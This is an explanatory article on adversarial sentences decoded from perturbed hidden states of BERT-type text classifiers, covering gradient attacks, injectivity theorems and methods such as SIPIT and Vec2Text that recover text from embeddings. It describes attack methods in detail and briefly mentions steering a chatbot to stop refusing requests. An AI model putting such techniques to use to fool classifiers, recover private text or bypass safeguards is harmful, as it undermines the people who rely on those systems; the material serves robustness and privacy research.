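# Adversarial sentences decoded from a text classifier's hidden representations, and whether they fool other models

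## Text classifiers, hidden states and adversarial examples

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, a favourable or an unfavourable film review, or one of four news topics. Most of the classifiers relevant here are neural networks built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Such a network turns a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) and computes its decision from them. Small, well-chosen changes to those vectors can flip the decision, but someone using a spam filter can enter only text, not vectors. In work published mostly between 2017 and 2023, researchers have therefore tried to turn altered vectors back into readable sentences, hoping that the sentences will also fool the classifier, and perhaps other classifiers, or be useful as extra training data.

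BERT-type models are old, but engineers still use them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts them first among five current families of fast decision models. It gives response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models and 0.5 to 5 seconds for a large language model that writes out its answer.

### From a sentence to a class score

*A Visual Guide to Using BERT for the First Time* (2021) uses the film review "a visually stunning rumination on love" as its example. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the review into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then adds a classification token at the front and a separator token at the end, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so a rare word like "rumination" may be split into several pieces.

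Next, the model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In BERT, the embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second of two paired sentences. In the smaller of the two published sizes, each vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "stunning" contains no information about the words around it.

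The smaller BERT has twelve hidden layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens, including those on both sides of it. The vectors these layers output are called hidden states. In a sentence that also contains "visually" and "love", after a few layers the hidden state for "stunning" depends on those words too.

For classification, BERT uses the last hidden state of the classification token. A final layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights to produce one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* gives an example from a small BERT-type model trained to tell positive from negative sentiment. For "I hate this so much!" the raw scores are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive, which softmax converts to 99.95% and 0.05%.

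Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, write the whole chain as

f(x) = f2(f1(f0(x)))

where x is the text, f0 is the embedding layer, f1 is the stack of hidden layers from the first to some chosen layer m, and f2 is everything after that, including the final scores. The embeddings are e = f0(x), the hidden states are h = f1(e), and the prediction is f2(h). The choice of m is free. If m is the last hidden layer, f2 is little more than the table of weights, while a lower m leaves more of the network in f2. For a review of N tokens, both e and h consist of N vectors of 768 numbers each.

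### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. Formal definitions tend to state only that the model must err, not that the correct label must stay the same. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022), for instance, the attacker looks for the smallest change ‖x′ − x‖ that pushes the input into a chosen wrong class. Keeping the change small is supposed to preserve the correct label.

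*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, a classifier should give the same answer.

Text has no such safe distance, because changing a single word can change the true label. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) give two examples of one-word changes in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*. In a scathing review of a horror film, they replaced "this sorry movie" with "that sorry movie", and their classifier's prediction went from negative to positive. The review is still clearly negative, so this is an adversarial example. In a positive review, their method found that moving "better" towards "worse" raises the classifier's error. Actually swapping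 the words may well make the review negative, in which case a prediction of "negative" is correct. A minimally changed sentence whose true label has changed is a counterfactual. It can be useful, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the model, and an experiment that counts every changed prediction as a success will confuse counterfactuals with adversarial examples.

### Gradient attacks on images

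The standard way to find an adversarial image uses the gradient of the loss. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the model f gives less probability to the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the image x, written ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker keeps the model fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the image so that the loss rises, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the model so that the loss falls.

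Goodfellow and colleagues do this in one step, with what they call the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The method moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that would fool the network.

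Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such tiny changes matter. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m̄, the sum increases by ε · m̄ · n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of pixels. With 150,000 inputs, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the increase is 10.5, which is much larger than the class scores in the sentiment example above. In their experiments, a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it. The attack used an ε of a quarter of the brightness range, at which people can still read the digits. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

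Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and keeps the result within bounds. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set back into it. If the allowed set is "no pixel more than ε from its original value", the projection clips each pixel to that range. FGSM is the single-step case. Repeating the step helps because the gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed, and PGD recomputes it after every step. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that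 no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

### Why the same step fails on words

All of this depends on pixel values being numbers, and on nearby numbers also being valid pixel values. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes clipping the values to the range from 0 to 255 after an attack, so that the result is still an image.

A token's number is only a label. In the Hugging Face example, "hate" has the number 5223. There is no token 5223.01, and token 5224 is just the next entry in the vocabulary, with no particular relation to hatred. Representing each word as a long row of zeros with a single one does not help, since a row with 0.99 in place of the one stands for no word. In the notation above, f1 and f2 are smooth functions but f0 is a table lookup, so one can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to h or e, but not with respect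 to the text.

A second difficulty, which would remain even if the first were solved, is that readers notice a changed word or letter far more easily than a changed pixel, as Goyal and colleagues note. Many researchers therefore attack text classifiers by editing the text itself instead of the vectors. They misspell words, swap in synonyms or add sentences, and then check the classifier's output.

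### Perturbing embeddings during training

The early answer was to do without the text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added the perturbation to the word embeddings while they trained the classifier. Their models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and predate BERT. At each training step they computed

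δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with g = ∇ₑL(f2(f1(e)), y)

so that δ is a vector of length ε that points in the direction of steepest rise in the loss. They then trained the model to give the right answer for e + δ as well as for e. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a fixed spread, because otherwise the model could have made the perturbation negligible by learning enormous embeddings. A variant, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels. It penalises the model whenever a small perturbation changes its output probabilities, whatever the right answer may be, and so can also use unlabelled text.

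The label-free variant lowered the error rate on IMDB, a set of film reviews, from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise of comparable size helped less than either kind of adversarial perturbation. This fits the linear argument, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

Miyato and colleagues offered training on perturbed embeddings as regularization, that is, as a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They described the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an outside attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Later training methods, including *TAVAT* (2020), took more steps to compute each perturbation, as PGD does.

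They also listed the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the embedding space of the model without adversarial training, and "bad" was among them. The two words fit into the same sentences, so language-model training can place them close together. A short step in embedding space can therefore reach a word with the opposite meaning, so bounding the length of δ does not preserve the true label the way bounding pixel changes does.

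Sato and colleagues wanted the text back. For the word at position t, with embedding e_t, and every word k in the vocabulary, with embedding w_k, they defined a direction of length one,

d_k = (w_k − e_t)/‖w_k − e_t‖₂

and allowed only perturbations that are weighted sums of such directions. The gradient then sets the weights. To save computation they kept only the ten nearest words at each position. The largest weight now has a plain reading: replacing this word by that one looks like the most damaging change. With unrestricted perturbations, the closest matching words made no sense. In one case the nearest reading was to replace the end-of-sentence marker with "Analyze".

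They expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, but on the whole it did not. In their own runs on IMDB, the error rate was 7.05% without adversarial training, 6.12% with the method of Miyato and colleagues, and 6.08% with the restricted version. On the shorter reviews of the Rotten Tomatoes set, the error rates were 17.36%, 15.84% and 14.24%, respectively. On DBpedia, which involves sorting Wikipedia pages by category, the restricted version had a slightly higher error rate than no adversarial training (0.99% against 0.94%).

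The method is much less developed as a way to generate adversarial sentences. The perturbed vector is still a blend of directions and doesn't correspond to any word. To get a sentence, Sato and colleagues found the position with the largest perturbation and replaced the word there with the one that best matched the perturbation. This changes one word completely and leaves the others alone, so it isn't the change whose effect on the loss they had computed. They print a few sentences that fooled the classifier but give no success rate. The procedure also doesn't check whether the new word fits its neighbours. In one of their examples, "The essence of this film" became "The essence from THIS film".

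### Encode, perturb, decode, check

The methods in the following sections replace the word-by-word lookup with a decoder, which is a model or layer that turns a whole set of vectors into text. They differ in many details but share four steps.

1. **Encode.** The attacker runs the sentence x through an encoder and keeps the vectors. If the encoder is the classifier itself, these are e = f0(x) and h = f1(e). It can also be part of a separate autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder trained together so that text turned into a vector can be turned back into text.
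2. **Perturb.** The attacker adds a small δ to the vectors, usually by following a gradient as in PGD. With a perturbation of the embeddings, the aim is to make L(f2(f1(e + δ)), y) as large as possible while ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and the altered hidden state is h′ = f1(e + δ). One can also alter the hidden state directly, h′ = h + δ.
3. **Decode.** A decoder D turns the altered vectors into a sentence, x′ = D(h′).
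4. **Re-encode and check.** The classifier reads x′ from the beginning, and the attacker looks at f(x′) = f2(f1(f0(x′))).

BERT already has a candidate for D, its masked-language-model head, which maps each hidden state to a score for every token in the vocabulary. The head is the output layer for BERT's training task, in which Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a text and had the model predict them. Yuan and colleagues use this head as the decoder in their attack, T-PGD. In their illustration, the attack changes the first "good" in the review "George, hire good real director and good writers please" to "great". Because the decoder picks the token with the highest score, a small δ often leaves the sentence unchanged until it has grown enough for another token to score highest.

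The fourth step, re-encoding x′, is needed because f(x′) may still give the right class even when the perturbation has worked and f2(h′) gives the wrong one. When the classifier processes x′, it computes a new hidden state, f1(f0(x′)), which generally differs from h′, and there may be no sentence that produces h′ exactly. Decoding may therefore undo the error, so the attack success rate (the share of attacked, originally correctly classified inputs for which the prediction becomes wrong) should count only sentences that have passed the re-encoding check. This check covers only the first of the two conditions for an adversarial example. The classifier cannot be used to determine whether x′ still deserves the label of x, because its own prediction is in doubt.

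### What the attacker can see

How an attacker carries out these steps depends on access to the victim model, the one the attack is meant to fool. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's structure and all its parameters and can compute gradients through it. With score access, the attacker can submit texts and see the predicted class and the model's confidence, which is enough to try word swaps and keep those that lower the confidence. With decision-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class, so a swap that nearly causes an error looks the same as one that has no effect.

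Yuan and colleagues say that attackers seldom have white-box access in practice, and in 2023 they called the decision-only setting "rarely investigated" for text. That description is now out of date, since *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) cites at least six attacks designed for that setting.

An attacker can use gradient-based methods to perturb vectors without white-box access to the victim by taking the gradient from another model. This can be a proxy trained on similar data or, as Goyal and colleagues describe, a replica trained on the victim's outputs for many queries. The attacker then encodes, perturbs and decodes on their own machine, and the victim only has to classify the finished sentences.

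## Theory: whether an altered hidden state corresponds to any sentence

A preimage of a hidden state is a sentence that produces that state when the model processes it. If every altered state h′ had a preimage, an ideal decoder would return it, the classifier would compute h′ again, and the re-encoding check would always pass. Two recent theorems make this very unlikely. The first, from October 2025, shows that unaltered states almost never have more than one preimage. The second, from April 2026, shows that altered states almost never have any. Both theorems are about models that generate text, so applying them to BERT-type classifiers takes some further argument.

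### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, the models behind most chatbots, have this property with probability one. Their layers resemble BERT's, except that each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state depends on the whole input.

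Write r(s; θ) for the final hidden state at the last token of an input s, in a model with parameters θ. Suppose that the initial parameters come from any random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all inputs s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. The probability refers to the random starting parameters, not to the choice of sentences.

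This isn't obvious, because some components of a transformer discard information when taken alone. Layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). But two sentences would give the same output only if their vectors were related in exactly this way, and there are only finitely many sentences. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ sequences of 20 tokens, but even that many sequences produce only separate points in a continuous space of 768 dimensions.

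### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof holds the sentences fixed and varies the parameters. For two different inputs, define

c(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖₂²

which is zero exactly when the two states coincide, an event known as a collision. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Sums, products, exponentials, softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU all have this property, and so does anything built from them by composition.

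A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For instance, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area, so a random point in the plane has probability zero of lying on it. Functions with corners may not have this property. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is zero on half of the number line.

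To finish the argument for a pair of inputs, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters at which the two do not collide. If the last tokens differ, they set the layers' weights to zero, so that every layer passes its input through unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the lengths differ, they again set the weights to zero and give the two last positions different position vectors. If the inputs differ only at some earlier point, they set up one attention head, a component through which one token's vector draws on the others, so that the last token copies information from the first place where the inputs differ. Each pair's collision set therefore has measure zero, and because there are finitely many pairs, so does the union of these sets.

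Training could still spoil this, since it moves the parameters in a far from random way. One step of gradient descent is the map φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), with step size η. To make collisions likely, it would have to squash a region with volume onto a set without volume, which is possible only where the determinant of its derivative, I − η∇²L(θ), is zero. That determinant is again real-analytic. At θ = 0 it comes out as

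(1 − η²‖w‖₂²)ᵈ

where d is the length of the hidden vectors and w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the correct one. For η below 1 this is positive, so the determinant isn't zero everywhere and vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Each step thus turns a distribution with a density into another distribution with a density, and the parameters avoid the collision set for any finite number of steps.

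### Exceptions, and how close two states can be

Setting a model's parameters by hand can make it non-injective. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. The proof doesn't cover ReLU and other non-smooth activations, though this does not mean that models using them must have collisions.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately and to Adam, the optimizer that most developers use. This extension, too, treats parameters as exact real numbers. It leaves out training with clipped gradients or at low precision.

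Rounding is the exception that matters most in practice, because computers store every number with limited precision. In a sample of 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no two with the same last-token state in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few collisions. When Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the models' weights to 4 bits, they found none. The two findings are compatible because rounding states merges nearby ones directly, whereas rounding the weights only gives a slightly different model.

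Different states can also be very close together. Among 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues ran through Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Von Strauss proves that the states in a finite set stay distinct if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two, and that a larger disturbance could move the closest pair to their midpoint.

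The same bound limits how small an attacker's perturbation can be. If a perturbation moves h by less than half the distance to the nearest other sentence's state, the altered point is still closer to h than to any other sentence's state, so a decoder that picks the closest state returns the original sentence. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a token-by-token version of this for SIPIT, their algorithm for recovering text from hidden states.

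### Altered states usually have no preimage

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any prompt could produce the hidden states that result from activation steering. In this technique, someone with access to a model's internals adds a vector v to its hidden states while it runs, for example to stop a chatbot from refusing requests. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The function from prompts to hidden states is clearly not surjective, because it reaches only one point per prompt. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the space "holes". The claim that needs proof is that steering moves hidden states into these holes.

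If the steering vector v is drawn from a distribution with a density, the probability that a steered state equals the state of any prompt at any position is zero. In practice, v is usually the average state over one set of prompts minus the average over another. The result still holds for such vectors if each set has at least two prompts, the prompts vary in length, and no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues regard these conditions as realistic. The last condition is doubtful for chat models, because their prompts all start with the same formatting tokens, but a different proof might not need it.

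One can also choose v so that the steered state exactly matches a given prompt's state at one position, but they prove that the two sequences of states then almost surely differ at the next position.

The proofs use Nikolaou and colleagues' method. The squared distance between the steered and natural states is real-analytic in the parameters, and a hand-built example shows that it isn't zero everywhere. The theorems don't cover rounding or establish how close a steered state can come to a natural one. In tests on three small models, Mishra and colleagues found no prompt that reproduced the steered states, and picking the nearest token at each position mostly recovered the original prompt.

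The perturbation in an attack on a classifier comes from a gradient, rather than from random sampling or a difference of averages. For a single step, a simpler argument is enough. If the step has direction u and length ε, the altered state is h + εu, which moves along a straight line as ε grows. There are finitely many sentences, so the altered state can equal the state of a sentence at only finitely many values of ε. Every other value gives a state without a preimage.

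If the attacker perturbs the embeddings instead, the altered state f1(e + εu) moves along a curve as ε varies. The curve starts at h when ε = 0, so in a real-analytic network it can meet the hidden state of another sentence, if that state differs from h, at only finitely many values of ε in any bounded range. It can return to h infinitely often in such a range only if the perturbation never changes the state. Attacks with many steps and projections are harder to analyse exactly, but nothing in them pulls the result towards a sentence's state.

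Although each unaltered hidden state corresponds to one sentence, an altered state h′ usually corresponds to none. Decoding h′ therefore produces a sentence x′ whose own state, h″ = f1(f0(x′)), usually only approximates h′. The attack's success depends on the size and direction of the error h″ − h′.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states consist of two numbers, and that a classifier of film reviews predicts "positive" if the first number is below 3 and "negative" if it is above 3. Suppose also that only three sentences exist, all of them favourable:

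- A, "a warm and funny film", with hidden state (1, 0)
- B, "a warm and funny movie", with hidden state (2.5, 1)
- C, "a film both warm and droll", with hidden state (5, 1)

The classifier gets A and B right and C wrong. The attacker starts from A, where the gradient points straight at the boundary, so a step of length ε moves the hidden state to (1 + ε, 0). An ideal decoder then returns the sentence whose state is nearest to that point.

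| Step length ε | Altered state | Prediction from altered state | Decoded sentence | Prediction after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | positive | A | positive |
| 1.5 | (2.5, 0) | positive | B | positive |
| 2.5 | (3.5, 0) | negative | B | positive |
| 3.5 | (4.5, 0) | negative | C | negative |

With a step of 2.5, the altered state crosses the boundary. Its distances from A, B and C are 2.5, 1.41 and 1.80, so the decoder returns B. The classifier then computes B's own state, (2.5, 1), and classifies the review correctly. The attack fails even though it flipped the prediction inside the network and changed a word of the text.

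With a step of 3.5, the distances are 3.5, 2.24 and 1.12, so the decoder returns C and the attack succeeds. The altered state crosses the boundary at a step of 2, but the nearest sentence doesn't change from B to C until 2.75. With any step between these two lengths, the altered vector fools the classifier but the decoded sentence, B, does not.

The attack can also succeed without a longer step. If C's state were (4, 0.5) instead of (5, 1), it would be 0.71 away from (3.5, 0), and a step of 2.5 would be enough. The outcome depends on which sentences have hidden states nearby as well as on the perturbation.

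Let m be the distance from h′ back to the decision boundary, and let r = ‖h″ − h′‖₂ be the decoding error. If r < m, the decoded sentence must also be on the wrong side, because the error is too short to reach the boundary. This holds for curved boundaries too, with m as the distance to their nearest point. In the successful attack with the original numbers, m is 1.5 and r is 1.12, so success was guaranteed. In the failed attack, m is 0.5 and r is 1.41. With C moved, m is 0.5 and r is 0.71, so success is not guaranteed, but the attack still succeeds because the error happens to point away from the boundary.

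### Whether an attacker needs an exact preimage

An attacker wants a wrong prediction, and any sentence whose hidden state falls in the wrong decision region produces one. Logically, then, it doesn't matter that no sentence has exactly the altered state. The theorems rule out exact matches to single points, but a decision region has volume and contains the states of a vast number of sentences. In the example, the step of 3.5 succeeds although no sentence has the state (4.5, 0).

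Mishra and colleagues conclude only that successful steering is not in itself evidence that a prompt could do the same, and they accept that prompts may get past a model's safeguards through different internal states. The objection is even stronger for classifiers than for chatbots, because a classifier outputs one of a few classes. A sentence can therefore produce the same wrong output as h′ even if its hidden state is not close to h′.

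But "any sentence in the wrong region" is too broad, because the region also contains all the sentences that belong there. The distances don't show whether the original label still fits. If C read "a cold and humourless film" and kept its coordinates, every number in the table would stay the same, but the last row would show a counterfactual with a correct prediction.

The length of the step also matters. An attack that uses the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction stops just past the boundary, where m is close to zero, so even a slight decoding error may undo the attack. A longer step can increase m, but it also moves the state further from the original sentence, so the nearest sentence may have a different meaning. The state may also end up far from any sentence, which makes r larger.

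There may be a useful range of step lengths between these extremes, depending on how the states of real sentences are arranged around the boundary, which neither theorem describes. Decoded attacks may therefore succeed even without an exact preimage, but a perturbation that fools the classifier only suggests where to look for a sentence.

### BERT-type classifiers and pooled vectors

Much of the injectivity proof also applies to BERT. Nikolaou and colleagues show that attention is real-analytic whether it runs in one direction or both, and their hand-built example works in either case. BERT's activation function, GELU, is also real-analytic.

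BERT also normalizes its vectors after each layer's addition instead of before, puts its classification token first instead of last, and finishes training on class labels instead of next-token prediction. Each difference requires a new hand-built example or a new check of the training step. None looks like a serious obstacle, but neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss do this work. There is therefore good reason to expect a trained BERT classifier to be injective, but this has not been proven.

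Attacks that decode all N hidden vectors of a sentence require only that different sentences differ in at least one of those vectors. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that they do at every layer of a transformer with random weights, but does not prove it for a trained one. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that two inputs could differ somewhere in the full set and still share the one vector that a model uses for its output.

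Pooling compresses the vectors of all tokens into one, which can destroy injectivity. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average as two copies of (0.5, 0.5). The same problem arises if one averages BERT's embeddings, taken as sums of token and position vectors. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same token vectors and the same position vectors in different pairings, so their averages are equal whatever the parameters are, and c(θ) is zero everywhere.

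After a layer of attention, each vector depends on the words and their positions, so the averages for two different sentences should generally differ. A proof would again need, for each pair of sentences, an example in which their averages differ. This argument does not cover max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, because max pooling isn't real-analytic.

The negative result extends more easily to other representations, because the straight-line argument assumes only that there are finitely many sentences. It holds for BERT's hidden states, the classification token's vector, an average over tokens, or the output of a separate autoencoder's encoder. In each case, a step of arbitrary length almost always leads to a vector that no sentence produces.

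Even where injectivity holds, it guarantees little about what a decoder can recover. In principle, a single class score could be different for every one of the 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ sequences of 20 tokens. If the scores lay between −10 and 10, neighbouring scores would on average differ only in about the 89th decimal place, far beyond the precision of any classifier's arithmetic. A hidden state contains many more numbers than a single score, but experiments are needed to determine how much of a sentence a practical decoder can recover from it.

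## Reconstruction tests: how much of a sentence can be recovered from its hidden states

The simplest such experiment computes the hidden states h of an ordinary sentence x and decodes them without perturbing them. A perfect decoder would return x. Any difference between x and the reconstruction x̂ = D(h) comes from the decoder alone, and will also affect an attack that uses the same decoder.

### Decoding unaltered states as a control

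An adversarial sentence x′ = D(h′) may differ from x because of the perturbation, or because the decoder would have changed the sentence anyway. Comparing x′ with both x and x̂ separates the two causes. Success rates need the same correction. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of an attack's sentences wrong, and 8% of the original sentences wrong after they are encoded and decoded without a perturbation. The perturbation has then added 22 percentage points to the error rate.

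Decoding can change a sentence even when its hidden states have not been perturbed. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) decoded a line from a film review, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", from each layer of BERT. The sentence decoded from layer 9 was intact, but at layer 12 "bittersweet" had become "sadseet". In an attack on a sentiment classifier, such a shift towards "sad" could be mistaken for an effect of the gradient unless the unperturbed states were also decoded as a control.

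Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did run the control. They edited the vectors of short biographies to change the subject's gender, then turned both the edited and the unedited vectors back into text. They measured the perplexity of each text, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. Under Mistral 7B, perplexity was 22.62 for the original biographies, 18.17 for the unedited reconstructions and between 18.29 and 19.14 after the three kinds of edit. The unedited reconstructions show that the decoder, rather than the edits, made the biographies more predictable. Human raters compared the edited biographies only with the originals, so the decoder may be the reason they found the text harder to read after two of the female-to-male edits.

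### Reading BERT layer by layer

Kao and colleagues used BERT's masked-language-model head as the decoder. During pre-training the head receives only the last layer's hidden states, but they applied it to every layer without further training. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, it recovered more than 80% of the tokens from the intermediate layers of most models they tried. The exceptions were BERT-large and layer 0, the embeddings. Fine-tuning a model to classify sentiment changed the result only in the last few layers, so an attacker can use the published BERT's head to recover tokens from a classifier's intermediate layers.

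A token accuracy of 80% still means four wrong tokens, on average, in a sentence of 20. But the hidden states do contain most of the information, since a trained decoder can recover it. In *InvBERT*, Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021) asked whether libraries could safely publish BERT's output vectors in place of copyrighted books. They trained a small network to identify the token behind each vector. After training on 5.9 million lines of fan fiction, it reconstructed 99.3% of new sentences from the same genre without error. With a tenth of the training data it reconstructed 97.7%, with a hundredth 79.0%, and with a thousandth 21.8%. The best of these decoders did worse on unfamiliar text, getting 86.9% of sentences right in older books from Project Gutenberg.

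The weakest decoder turned "his inferiors, not his equals" into "his enemies, not his friends". Its errors can be fluent and plausible, so they are hard to distinguish from the word substitutions an attack is supposed to produce.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, followed tokens through all twelve layers of the smaller BERT, using inputs that averaged 58 tokens. For each hidden state they looked up the nearest input embedding. This worked well up to about layer 4, then got steadily worse. When they first applied a learned linear map, the lookup found the right token for 93% of the last layer's states. This task is easier than decoding, because the lookup chooses only among the tokens of the same input, not among the 30,000 in the vocabulary. A map trained on layer 1 did badly on the last two layers, but one trained on layer 12 also worked on the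 earlier layers. This fits the finding that a head trained on the last layer can decode states from the middle layers.

They also used gradients to estimate how much each hidden state depends on its own token. The token's median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. The token can still be identified from a late hidden state, but that state depends mostly on the rest of the sentence. Moving a late hidden state is therefore not the same as moving one word towards another.

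### SIPIT: searching token by token

Instead of training a decoder, one can search for the text that reproduces the observed states. SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, does this for decoder-only models. It needs the model itself and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. Because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, the search can proceed from left to right:

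1. Run the model on one candidate token after another until one of them reproduces the first observed state, within a small tolerance. This is the first token.
2. Keep that token, append candidates for the second position, and stop when the second state matches.
3. Continue in the same way to the end.

Recovering the text "a b" one token at a time from a vocabulary of a, b and c takes at most six trials. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, it takes at most 600,000 trials, a tiny fraction of the number of possible texts. By the injectivity theorem, only the right token matches exactly, with probability one.

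To test fewer tokens, SIPIT puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token. It uses gradient descent to move this vector so that the mismatch with the observed state shrinks, and after each step it tries the nearest token it has not yet ruled out.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of which were random strings. It recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when candidates were tried in random order. It also made no errors on 50 ten-token prompts with versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B whose weights were rounded to 4 bits. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

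This left-to-right search does not work for BERT because every state after the first layer also depends on the tokens to its right, so the search can't confirm the first token without knowing the rest.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski applied a variant to the last layer of GPT-2 small, using ten-token pieces of web text. They let the adjustable vector settle completely before testing any real tokens near it. With 1,000 optimisation steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5%. They credit the larger number of candidates, but 2,000 steps with up to 2,000 candidates already gave about 84%, so the extra steps must have helped too. On 100 prompts given to both methods, SIPIT made no errors and was at least 27 times as fast.

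The slower method failed mostly on common function words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. It almost always recovered names and technical terms.

The method's output can also be checked without the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski ran each recovered token through the model and measured how far the resulting state was from the observed one. The accumulated error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts and ended up about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with a mistake. This check re-encodes the text and compares hidden states instead of predicted classes. An altered state almost never has a preimage, so the error should be sizeable whichever token the method chooses.

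### Vec2Text: correcting a guess from one vector

Often there is only one vector for the whole text. Search engines, for example, store such vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered text from these pooled vectors with a method they called Vec2Text. It doesn't need the encoder's parameters or gradients, only the ability to submit texts to the encoder and see their vectors. Write φ for the encoder and e = φ(x) for the vector to decode. (Here e is the output for a whole text, not the token embeddings of the earlier sections.)

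1. A language model, trained on pairs of texts and vectors, writes a first guess x⁽⁰⁾ from e alone.
2. The encoder computes the guess's own vector, ê⁽⁰⁾ = φ(x⁽⁰⁾).
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives e, ê⁽⁰⁾, the difference e − ê⁽⁰⁾ and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for up to 50 rounds. In the strongest version, the method carries several guesses along and after each round keeps those whose vectors are closest to e.

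One of their texts describes Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess described him only as "an artist" born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target, where 1 means the same direction. The second guess got the year and profession right but the day and town wrong, even though its similarity was 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

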